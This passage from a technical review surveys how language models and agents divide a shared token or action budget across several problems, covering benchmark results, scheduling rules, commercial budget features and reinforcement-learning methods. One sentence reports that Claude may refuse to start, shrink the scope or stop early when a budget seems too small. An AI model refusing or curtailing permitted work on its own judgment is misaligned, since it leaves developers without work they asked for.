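Interference can therefore raise or lower the score. Other problems in the prompt reduce needless checking on easy questions but lead to omissions and errors on hard ones. The contests of Wang and colleagues contain both kinds of problem, and their oracle uses only results from problems posed alone. The gap of 1.16 correct answers combines the effects of poor division, interference and luck in the oracle's score. The control with one marked problem rules out the long prompt as the main cause, but it does not rule out the effect of the model's own earlier reasoning.

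The runs without a budget, which Wang and colleagues used to set the limits, could help narrow down the cause. If a model misses problems in those runs that it solves when given them alone, a shortage of tokens can't be the reason. Any further loss at the 80% limit, beyond the oracle's own loss, would be better evidence that the model divides the budget badly.

The limits may also be tighter than they look. In Srivastava and colleagues' runs with five questions in one prompt, the two models tested used about 43% as many reasoning tokens per question as they did on questions alone. If the contest models shorten their reasoning to the same degree, a limit of 80% of normal contest use is only about a third of what the six problems would take separately. This doesn't cause the gap, because the oracle works within the same limit. But even the looser budget would force a model to choose how to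 divide its tokens. A model that took the problems in order and reasoned for as long as it does on single problems would run out after about two.

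## Agents that share a budget of actions

A model that reasons without tools can judge its progress only from its own writing, while an agent can also run code and check the result. If a program fails its tests, the agent has new evidence about how much more work the problem needs, and it can redivide the remaining budget. It could then do better than the best fixed division, like the solver that sometimes finished problem C early.

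### How R³-Bench counts actions

Wang and colleagues also ran the six-problem contests of R³-Bench with command-line agents, whose shared budget limits actions instead of tokens. An action is a command that computes something, such as running a script, compiling or testing a program, or searching text. Reading files, saving source code and recording answers don't count. Each action counts once, however much computing it does and even if it fails. The agent sees how many actions it has used and how many remain. It can run its own tests, but it doesn't learn whether an answer is officially correct. After the budget runs out, it can still record answers it has already found.

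To link each action to a problem, the agent runs `focus_problem` to mark the active problem and `shelve_problem` before switching to another. Neither command counts against the budget. The system blocks any computation that has no active problem or that touches another problem's files.

As in the contests without tools, the limits are 20% and 80% of what each model used without a budget. Across the six main models, this gives very small numbers:

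| Field | Actions for six problems, 20% budget | 80% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 to 3 | 6 to 13 |
| Programming | 2 to 8 | 10 to 32 |
| Abstract reasoning | 1 to 2 | 6 to 8 |

Reasoning in text uses no actions. At the 20% budget, Claude Opus 4.8 had a single action for each mathematics contest and solved 4.46 problems on average. It could use that action on only one problem, so most of its correct answers came from text alone. In mathematics and abstract reasoning, the tighter budget therefore limits the model to a few computations but does not limit how much it can reason in text.

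### Results against the oracle

Models missed a smaller share of the oracle's score with tools than without them in 27 of 36 comparisons. Hy-3, a model from Tencent, accounts for six of the nine exceptions. For the other five models, the average gap to the oracle fell from 1.17 to 0.81 correct answers per contest with tools. With Hy-3 included, it fell only from 1.16 to 1.06.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from dividing the budget better. Feedback from tools may help an agent choose where to work, but reasoning in text doesn't count toward the action budget, so an agent can also attempt every problem without running out of tokens.

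Claude Opus 4.8 came closest to its oracle at the 80% budget, and Hy-3 was furthest away at both budgets. Each cell gives the model's average score and then its oracle's, out of six:

| Field | Opus 4.8, 20% | Opus 4.8, 80% | Hy-3, 20% | Hy-3, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.46 / 4.46 | 4.85 / 5.02 | 1.80 / 3.38 | 1.56 / 4.16 |
| Programming | 2.24 / 3.56 | 4.52 / 5.08 | 1.00 / 3.00 | 1.38 / 3.56 |
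| Abstract reasoning | 3.77 / 3.88 | 5.12 / 5.34 | 1.22 / 3.14 | 0.80 / 4.32 |

Hy-3 can use the tools well enough on one problem at a time. Its oracle score, which comes from single-problem runs, averaged 4.01 with tools and 4.24 without at the 80% budget. But its contest score was 1.25 with tools and 3.28 without. Something about handling six problems at the command line reduced its score by about two correct answers per contest, and a larger budget didn't help.

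### How often agents changed course

Ten annotators read the records of all 18,000 contest runs, with and without tools, and looked for substantive changes of strategy. A change counted only if the agent was following one strategy, observed something new, and then changed its target, method, order of work, checking or use of the budget. Making an initial plan or only marking a different problem as active didn't count.

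With tools, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 made such a change in 38.5% to 63.4% of their runs. The annotators found no such changes in the runs of Hy-3 or GPT-5.5. Many agents carried on as before after seeing a test fail or a calculation go wrong.

The two zeros may be too low. Annotators had to quote evidence for every change and record no change if the evidence was unclear, so they could have missed changes that the agent didn't explain. Only one person read each run, so we don't know how often two annotators would agree. An agent with one or two actions also has little chance to change course.

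Changing strategy isn't always necessary for a good score either. At the 80% budget, GPT-5.5 finished an average of 0.72 correct answers below its oracle. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did change strategy, finished 1.12 below.

### Why agents missed problems they could solve

The annotators also assigned a main cause to each problem that the oracle chose and the agent missed. The same model had solved each of these problems at least once when it worked on that problem alone.

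At the 20% budget, four models missed problems most often because they had spent their actions on other problems. This caused 42% of misses for GLM-5.2, 59% for Claude Opus 4.8, 66% for GPT-5.5 and 95% for Hy-3. Qwen3.7-Max missed problems most often because it reached them too late (40%). DeepSeek-V4-Pro's misses had more varied causes, the most common being badly formatted or incomplete submissions (27%) and misread tool output (24%).

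In one programming contest, DeepSeek-V4-Chat, a seventh model in the study, used all ten of its actions on one problem from the easy group, repairing one error after another. Its final program was wrong, and it never started the other five problems. It had solved four of those with two actions each when it worked on each separately, so eight actions could have been enough for four correct answers. Each repair may have looked worthwhile on its own, but the agent never compared the next repair with a first attempt at another problem.

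At the 80% budget, the most common cause of misses for four models was stopping after partial progress, where the agent started a problem but left it without submitting an answer. This accounted for 67% of the misses for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 55% for GPT-5.5, and 38% each for GLM-5.2 and Hy-3. Qwen3.7-Max's misses still tended to come from starting too late (43%), and Claude Opus 4.8's were split evenly among four causes.

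An agent can also submit an answer it has already noted is faulty while it still has budget. In an abstract reasoning contest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to build a palindrome from 68 letters. Its first attempt used only 65, and it noted that some letters were missing. After working on the other problems, it had one action left. It considered returning to the palindrome, but kept the faulty answer and left the action unused.

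### Two scheduling rules

Wang and colleagues tested whether simple rules could prevent some of these losses. They gave three models the 20% budget and compared each model's normal behaviour with two rules:

- **Probe rule.** The agent must spend one action on every problem before it spends a second on any of them. The system blocks commands that break the rule.
- **Probe-and-check rule.** The probe rule applies, and once every problem has had an action, the agent may check an unchanged answer only once more.

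| Model and field | No rule | Probe | Probe and check | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, programming | 2.60 | 4.10 | 3.86 | 4.90 |
| GLM-5.2, programming | 2.02 | 2.92 | 2.66 | 3.90 |
| Hy-3, programming | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.36 | 3.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mathematics | 4.48 | 4.56 | 4.90 | 5.28 |
| GLM-5.2, mathematics | 4.48 | 4.04 | 4.20 | 4.58 |
| Hy-3, mathematics | 1.80 | 1.64 | 1.58 | 3.38 |
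| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, abstract reasoning | 4.36 | 4.32 | 4.72 | 5.06 |
| GLM-5.2, abstract reasoning | 3.78 | 4.10 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
| Hy-3, abstract reasoning | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 3.14 |

Both rules helped every model in programming. The probe rule closed 65% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gap to the oracle, 48% of GLM-5.2's and 28% of Hy-3's. In the other two fields, the results depended on the model, and Hy-3 did worse under both rules.

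Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Compiling and testing a program is a good way to tell whether more work will help, whereas a quick calculation on a mathematics problem or puzzle may reveal little about this.

In programming, the three models had seven or eight actions, enough to try all six problems with one or two left over. Most of the gain therefore probably came from spreading actions across the problems, not from using feedback to decide where to spend more. In one contest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro without a rule spent three actions on each of two problems and one on a third, and solved two. Under the probe-and-check rule, it tried all six and solved four, spending its one spare action on a problem it still got wrong.

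In mathematics and abstract reasoning, the agents had only two or three actions, too few to probe all six problems. The probe rule therefore banned a second action on any problem, so an agent whose first script crashed couldn't run a corrected version.

The extra limit on checking could almost never have taken effect. In mathematics and abstract reasoning, the agents ran out of actions before it applied. In programming, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 had one action left after probing every problem, and the limit still allowed them to use it for a check. The differences in results between the two rules are therefore more likely to come from chance or the wording of the instructions than from blocked checks.

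### Paying credits for tokens, tests and hints

USACOArena also gives an agent one budget for several problems, but both reasoning and actions draw on it. In *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave each agent 20 million credits for a contest of 12 programming problems. Harder problems are worth more points, and the maximum total is 54. The agent spends credits on tokens, running tests and hints, and it sees its spending and score on every turn. Unlike in R³-Bench, it also learns which of its submissions are correct.

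In the main experiment, time used no credits, and tokens accounted for nearly all the credits spent. Each test used 10 of the 20 million credits available, and each hint used 500 to 1,500. A wrong submission added 100 to a penalty that only broke ties and didn't count towards the limit. Although hints used so little of the budget, the leading agents rarely took them, even when they were stuck.

The top two models, both from 2025, were Gemini-2.5-pro, which averaged 14.0 points and used 13.8 million credits, and GPT-5-Codex, which averaged 9.4 points and used 4.7 million. Gemini tried many problems and submitted many wrong answers, while GPT-5-Codex tried fewer and was usually right but left about three quarters of its budget unused.

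GPT-5-Codex also had the highest score in any single run, 29 points against Gemini's 19. Zhou and colleagues conclude that GPT-5-Codex's main weakness was strategy, not ability. But a best run also reflects luck and an easier contest, so it shows less about typical ability than they suggest. A comparison within one model family gives better support for trying more problems. On the hardest contest, the general GPT-5 averaged 20.3 points and GPT-5-Codex 8.0. Only 12.9% of GPT-5's submissions were correct, compared with 68.2% of GPT-5-Codex's, but wrong submissions carried almost no penalty. There were only three matches, and GPT-5's advantage might shrink if the penalty were large.

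Starting with the wrong problem can hurt an agent's result. When Gemini-2.5-pro worked on single problems, it used about 10 million credits, half a contest's budget, on each one it failed to solve. Most of the easiest problems took less than half a million. Zhou and colleagues report that in matches between two copies of Gemini, an early success tended to lead to a good result, whereas an agent that began with an intractable problem often used up much of its budget and then became too cautious.

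Halving the credit limit lowered Gemini's score in one contest from 13.2 to 8.3, while doubling it barely changed the score, at 13.0. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that the best agents are limited by ability rather than budget at the normal limit. But in the same tests, GPT-5-Codex scored 12.0 with the normal limit and 4.3 with either half or double the credits. More credits shouldn't cause such a drop, so there must be large variation between runs or some other difference between the tests. Either would also make Gemini's result weak evidence.

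Zhou and colleagues also had groups of Codex agents share a budget. A group that ran as many agents in parallel as possible scored 3 points because messages between the agents used up much of the budget. A group that worked cautiously in sequence scored 8 but took 300 minutes. A third group adjusted the number of parallel agents based on the remaining budget and scored 8 in much less time.

### Showing an agent its balance

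An agent can't adapt to a budget it doesn't know about. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested the effect of showing web-search agents how much of their budget was left as they answered questions. Each question has its own limits on searches and page visits, so the questions don't compete for actions, but the agent still has to divide its actions among different lines of search.

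A program called Budget Tracker adds a note after every tool result, showing how many searches and page visits the agent has used and how many it has left. With a limit of 100 searches and 100 page visits, it raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three tests. The program also advises the agent on how to search at different budget levels, so the counts alone may not explain the whole gain.

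On BrowseComp, a test of questions whose answers are hard to find online, Gemini-2.5-Pro without the tracker scored 10.3% with a limit of 10 and 12.6% with a limit of 100. At the higher limit, it usually stopped long before the budget ran out, averaging about 14 searches. With the tracker and a limit of 10, it scored 12.8% and cost 31% less than it did without the tracker at a limit of 100.

A fuller method, BATS, also keeps a plan of the search and checks each proposed answer. After each check, the agent accepts the answer, continues the same line of search, or switches to another. With a limit of 100, BATS raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's BrowseComp score from 12.6% to 24.6%. About half of this gain came from making further attempts after an answer had passed the check. When BATS stopped at the first such answer, it scored 18.7%, and without the checking step it scored 15.4%.

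The agents in R³-Bench also saw their balance, yet often spent it on the wrong problems.

### Budgets in commercial agents

Several companies now offer a budget for an agent's whole task, and some of these budgets cover several agents. Anthropic's advisory task budgets don't count earlier conversation again when the developer's program resends it. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent audits a code repository in three turns and uses 19,000 of its 100,000 tokens.

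The smallest budget Anthropic accepts is 20,000 tokens. If a budget is clearly too small for the task, Claude may refuse to start, reduce the scope or stop early with a partial result. Anthropic therefore advises developers to measure how many tokens their tasks use without a budget before setting one. In mid-2026, the feature wasn't available in Claude Code.

OpenAI's Codex enforces one token budget for all the agents in a run. The developer rka-oai (2026) defined this budget in a code change merged in June 2026. Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI*, describes how it works. Each agent receives the remaining total at the start and reminders as the budget shrinks. When the total runs out, agents finish the response they are writing but can't begin another, so the run may go slightly over the limit.

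Codex can count input and output tokens at different rates. A turn that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000 uses 11,000 tokens of the budget if both count in full, but 2,000 if output counts in full and input counts at a tenth. Vaughan gives a tenth as the default for input, but in the original code change both count in full unless the developer sets another rate.

The agents have no separate shares of the budget, so one stuck agent can use up the tokens that the others need. A developer can't, for example, reserve 60% for the main task and 40% for checking. Codex also has a goal mode, which limits the tokens for a single objective. The agent comes to a soft stop when that budget runs out, according to *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026).

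OpenAI also publishes instructions for developers who want their own program to enforce a spending limit. Before each call, the program reserves the most that the call could cost. In OpenAI's example, a request has 1,200 input tokens at up to $8 per million and at most 250 output tokens at $20 per million, so the program reserves $0.0146. After the call, it records the actual cost.

Docker's *Budget* guide describes enforced limits on money, tokens or working time in its software for running agents. A limit can cover every agent in a run, and the run stops when the agents exceed it. Developers can also create named budgets and assign agents to them. This lets a developer reserve some tokens for checking, for example, but the amounts have to be chosen before the work begins.

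## Training a model to divide the budget itself

Instructions and countdowns mostly didn't change models' habits. Reinforcement learning could change them by rewarding a model for its total score on several problems under one token limit. In ROI-Reasoning, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct this way, a small model that writes short worked solutions instead of long reasoning. The model receives three mathematics problems at once, answers them in the printed order and can't return to an earlier one.

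### Cost labels and skipping

Before each solution, the model writes a label that predicts the solution's length. Level-0 means fewer than 256 tokens, Level-1 means 256 to 512, and Level-2 means more than 512. Level-3 means the model skips the problem and writes "NA".

The first stage of training is fine-tuning on the model's own output:

1. The model solves single GSM8K and MATH problems. Zhao and colleagues keep the correct solutions and set each label from the number of tokens used.
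2. They do the same with sets of three problems, keeping only the sets in which all three answers are correct.
3. They add AIME problems and have the model try each problem several times. If every attempt fails, the training example becomes a Level-3 label and "NA".
4. They repeat this with sets of three, replacing the persistent failures with skips.

The skip label in this stage depends only on whether the model can solve the problem. A problem that takes 900 of the 1,024 available tokens is still labelled worth attempting if one attempt succeeded, even if two easier problems could be solved with those 900 tokens. The model therefore has to learn in the second stage to consider which other problems it could solve with the same tokens.

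### What the reward pays for

In the second stage, the model writes 12 responses to each three-problem test paper, and generation stops at 1,024 tokens. Each problem earns

reward = 1 if the answer is correct and the predicted level matches the actual level, otherwise 0.

The paper's reward is the sum of the rewards for its problems. As in GRPO, every token in a response gets the same advantage, which here is the paper's reward minus the average of the 12 rewards. The method leaves out GRPO's usual adjustments for response length and spread of rewards, which can bias how long a model reasons.

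A skipped problem earns no reward, but skipping it can raise the response's total reward by leaving more tokens for later problems. Suppose one response spends 800 tokens failing at an AIME problem and then has room to solve only one easy problem, while another skips the AIME problem and solves both of the others. If their labels are right, the rewards are 1 and 2. With a group average of 1.25, every token in the second response, including the skip label, gets an advantage of 0.75. Skipping the last problem has no benefit because no later problem can use the tokens.

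The label condition also affects how the model writes its solutions. A correct 260-token answer gets no reward if the label was Level-0. The model can avoid this by predicting better or by making its solution fit the label. Always choosing Level-0 and finishing within 256 tokens can work well under this reward, since three such solutions fit in 1,024 tokens.

The model is rewarded for an accurate label only when its answer is correct. Reinforcement learning therefore does not directly reward predicting that a failed attempt would be long, although the model needs such predictions to decide which problems to abandon.

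Predicted and actual levels agreed in 87% to 92% of cases, partly because the levels are broad and the model controls how much it writes. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make a harder prediction. It read part of a recorded run and either gave a range for the tokens still needed or declared the task impossible. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy at judging feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. But even after reinforcement learning, its ranges contained the true number at most 47% of the time.

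### Scores on three-problem papers

The test papers each combine one problem from GSM8K, one from MATH and one from the 2025 AIME. Medium papers mix the difficulties, and hard papers put the harder problems first. Each cell gives the score out of 3, followed by the reference-order regret, the loss relative to the model's own easy-to-hard score:

| Model | Medium, 1,024 tokens | Hard, 1,024 | Medium, 512 | Hard, 512 |
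|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 / 0.17 | 0.49 / 0.32 | 0.33 / 0.40 | 0.15 / 0.73 |
| Original model with TALE-EP | 0.43 / 0.05 | 0.38 / 0.16 | 0.28 / 0.30 | 0.18 / 0.53 |
| ROI-Reasoning | 1.13 / 0.02 | 1.12 / 0.02 | 0.97 / 0.11 | 0.93 / 0.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.41 / 0.08 | 1.27 / 0.17 | 0.65 / 0.45 | 0.32 / 0.73 |

On hard papers with 512 tokens, the original model solved the last problem 2% of the time, and the trained model solved it 43% of the time. Accuracy on the first problem also rose, from 7% to 11%, so the trained model didn't improve on later problems by doing worse on the first.

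The reported improvement of up to 417% compares the trained model's 0.93 with TALE-EP's 0.18. This version of TALE-EP works without any training. The model labels all three problems in one call and solves them in a second. On medium papers with 1,024 tokens, TALE-EP has a regret of 0.05 because its scores are similarly low in both orders, 0.43 and 0.45.

### What the labels add

Zhao and colleagues also trained versions without cost labels, using a reward that counts correct answers only:

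| Training | Medium, 1,024 | Hard, 1,024 | Medium, 512 | Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, with labels | 1.13 | 1.12 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuning only, with labels | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Both stages, no labels | 1.21 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Reinforcement learning only, no labels | 1.18 | 1.15 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

Plain reinforcement learning, which used no labels and no training in skipping problems, scored slightly higher than the complete method at 1,024 tokens, the budget used in training. A likely reason is that its reward counts every correct answer, as the test does, while the complete method's reward ignores correct answers with the wrong label.

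The labels helped a great deal at 512 tokens, a budget that none of the versions had trained on. The incentive to finish within 256 tokens may explain this, because shorter solutions can fit within a tighter limit. The comparison doesn't show whether labels would still help if the label-free version had also trained on 512-token papers.

Replacing the reinforcement learning with an outside program made almost no difference to the fine-tuned model's scores. The program selected solutions in order of predicted token count, lowest first, until the budget was full. It chose after the model had written all the solutions, so it couldn't shorten any of them.

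### Better division or better solving

A looser limit helps separate better division of the budget from other improvements. With 4,096 tokens, the budget hardly binds, yet the trained model still scored 38.0% of the available points on medium papers, compared with 22.6% for the original model. On hard papers, the trained model scored 1.13 out of 3 and the original scored 0.64. Even if the 512-token limit hadn't lowered the original model's score on hard papers, that score would have been only about 0.64. The trained model scored 0.93 under that limit, so at least 0.29 points came from something other than division. Some of this may be practice at answering three problems in the required format rather than better mathematics. Zhao and colleagues didn't test unrestricted reasoning on single problems, which could have distinguished these two explanations.

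The trained model also loses less of its score when the budget is tight. On hard papers, it kept 82% of its score when the limit was cut from 4,096 tokens to 512, while the original model kept 23%. Skill at mathematics doesn't prevent this loss. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a mathematics model of the same size, scored 1.42 on easy-first papers with 1,024 tokens, above the trained model's 1.15, but only 0.19 on hard papers with 512 tokens.

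Much of the protection seems to come from shorter solutions. The trained model scored about the same with 1,024 tokens as with 4,096. With five problems on a medium paper, raising the limit from 1,024 tokens to 1,536 increased its score only from 40.6% to 41.0%. Its solutions are so short that, at these limits, it rarely has to take tokens from one problem to solve another.

In one published example, both the fine-tuned model and the fully trained one solved the first two problems on a hard paper. The first used 297 tokens on them and ran out before finishing the third. The second used 183 and solved all three, without skipping anything. (Contrary to the described design, this paper contains no AIME problem.)

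Models can learn to be this brief without learning to divide a budget. Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *ConPress* that two reasoning models shortened their work on a question by 43% and 49% when the prompt also asked "1+1=?". A hard second question had about the same effect, so the models weren't saving tokens in proportion to what the other question needed. They then gave models three questions per prompt with ample room to answer, collected the correct solutions, and fine-tuned models on each solution separately. Average token use on single questions fell by 34% to 49% across three models, and average accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points.

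An equal split would have been a useful comparison for ROI-Reasoning. If the trained model did as well when a program gave each problem a third of the tokens, its advantage would come from writing efficiently rather than from deciding how to divide the budget.

### Other lengths, subjects and points

The model trained only on three-problem papers, but it also outperformed the original on papers with four and five problems. On five-problem medium papers with 1,024 tokens, it scored 40.6%, slightly more than the 37.9% scored by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model without this training that has almost five times as many parameters. With 1,536 tokens, the larger model scored higher, at 52.8% compared with 41.0%.

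Zhao and colleagues trained separate versions for multiple-choice questions and for programming. On multiple-choice papers, the trained model scored 1.38 or 1.39 out of 3 in every setting, while the original scored between 0.06 and 0.48. The trained model did equally well with 512 and 256 tokens, which suggests that neither limit mattered much. After fine-tuning alone, the model used about 155 tokens on a whole hard paper.

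When the hardest question came first instead of last, the fine-tuned model spent 38 tokens on it instead of 45, and its accuracy on the easiest question rose from 38.5% to 61.6%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rise to the saved tokens, but this is doubtful. Seven tokens matter little when about 100 are left over, and the model did worst on the easiest question when that question came first, with the whole budget available.

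Skipping is also a poor choice in this test. The hardest questions come from GPQA and have four options, so a blind guess is right a quarter of the time and takes very few tokens. The fine-tuned model, which Zhao and colleagues deliberately didn't train to guess, got only 10% to 14% of them right.

In programming, training mainly protected the model against a bad problem order. It raised the score on hard papers with a 256-token limit from 0.02 to 0.73. But with the same limit and the problems in easy-first order, an untrained code model of the same size scored 1.32, while the trained model scored 0.87.

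Zhao and colleagues also re-scored the mathematics answers, with three points for an AIME problem, two for MATH and one for GSM8K. On hard papers with 512 tokens, the trained model earned 25.3% of the points and the original 4.7%. Neither model had the point values when it answered, so this doesn't test whether training would make a model favour questions worth more points.

### Rewarding correct answers alone

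Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, used a reward close to the label-free version, but with models that write long reasoning. They trained models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters on sets of three problems in random order. In the smaller model's training, each set shared 5,120 tokens. The reward has no cost labels and no credit for skipping:

reward = 2 × share of correct answers + 1 if every problem has an answer in the right format.

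Each correct answer adds 0.67 to the reward, but the model forfeits 1 if even one answer is missing. This gives it a strong incentive to save enough tokens to answer every problem, even with a guess, and discourages it from abandoning any problem outright.

After training, the larger model used 16% to 32% fewer tokens on single problems and scored higher on all five mathematics tests. Its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 70.0% to 83.3%, a gain of four problems. As with ROI-Reasoning, training on several problems at once also changed how the model solved single problems.

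After training, the smaller model's score with five AMC problems in one prompt rose from 22.5% to 50.0%, but its score with five AIME problems fell from 26.7% to 16.7%. The limit in these tests was 32,768 tokens, so they measure how well the model handles several problems at once rather than how it divides a scarce budget.

When Yang and colleagues added an explicit penalty for length, training collapsed and the model produced short, wrong answers. They conclude that fixed limits are fundamentally better than penalties. But in one of their tests, three correct answers earned 5 and the length penalty could never exceed 1, so long, correct answers still scored higher than short, wrong ones. The collapse therefore probably came from the training process. L1, described earlier, was trained with a penalty to follow length targets and didn't collapse.

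### How to penalise overspending

Both methods cut off training runs at the limit. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compares this with other choices, using models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Its agents divide a budget of tokens, tool calls or turns among the steps of a single task rather than among separate problems. The agent sees its total and remaining budget at every turn and trains on a range of budgets.

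The regret in this table is the average shortfall, in percentage points, from whichever method solved the most tasks within each budget:

| What happens when a training run exceeds its budget | Regret |
|---|---|
| The run stops at the limit | 7.56 |
| The run continues but earns zero | 3.33 |
| The run continues but earns −1 | 6.00 |
| A penalty that rises with how often runs overspend | 7.46 |
| The same kind of penalty, plus one for the size of the overrun | 2.92 |

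Letting a run continue past the limit and giving it zero reward worked better than stopping it there, possibly because the model also learns from what it did after the limit. Agents trained with the −1 penalty generally stayed within budget most often but solved fewer tasks, perhaps because they became too cautious near the limit.

The zero-reward rule would need to change when several problems share one budget. A model that solves two problems and then exceeds the budget on the third should still be rewarded for the first two, or training would discourage it from starting the third.

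Some agents trained on many budgets learned to adjust their behaviour to the budget. The larger agents trained with three of the better rewards made about 1.9 tool calls per turn when limited to 10 turns, and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. An agent trained on the same budgets but rewarded only for task success made about one call per turn whatever the budget. Zhao and colleagues trained their model with a single limit, and it gained nothing from a larger one.

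### Fixed order and early commitments

In ROI-Reasoning, the model can't return to a problem it has skipped, even if it has tokens left. In one example, it skips the first problem, an AIME question about the area of a heptagon. It then solves the other two in a few lines each and finishes with much of its 512-token budget unused.

A wrong label can also lead the model to use up the rest of the budget on one problem. On another test paper, the model predicted that finding the smallest five-digit palindrome divisible by 11 would take fewer than 256 tokens. It then tested candidates one by one until the budget ran out, and never reached a simple addition problem about football matches.

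A model could avoid some of these losses by reconsidering how many tokens to use on a problem while attempting it. Lin and colleagues stopped agents as soon as the agents declared a task impossible, which saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. With a shared budget, the saved tokens could go to other problems.

None of these trained models chooses the order in which it works on separate problems. To learn to order them by difficulty, a model would have to overcome a strong habit of working without regard to it. In the five-question exams of Fan and colleagues, untrained models could start with any question, and the correlation between a question's difficulty and when the models worked on it was −0.03. The trained models are also small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and the two methods that trained on separate problems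 used models of at most 4 billion.
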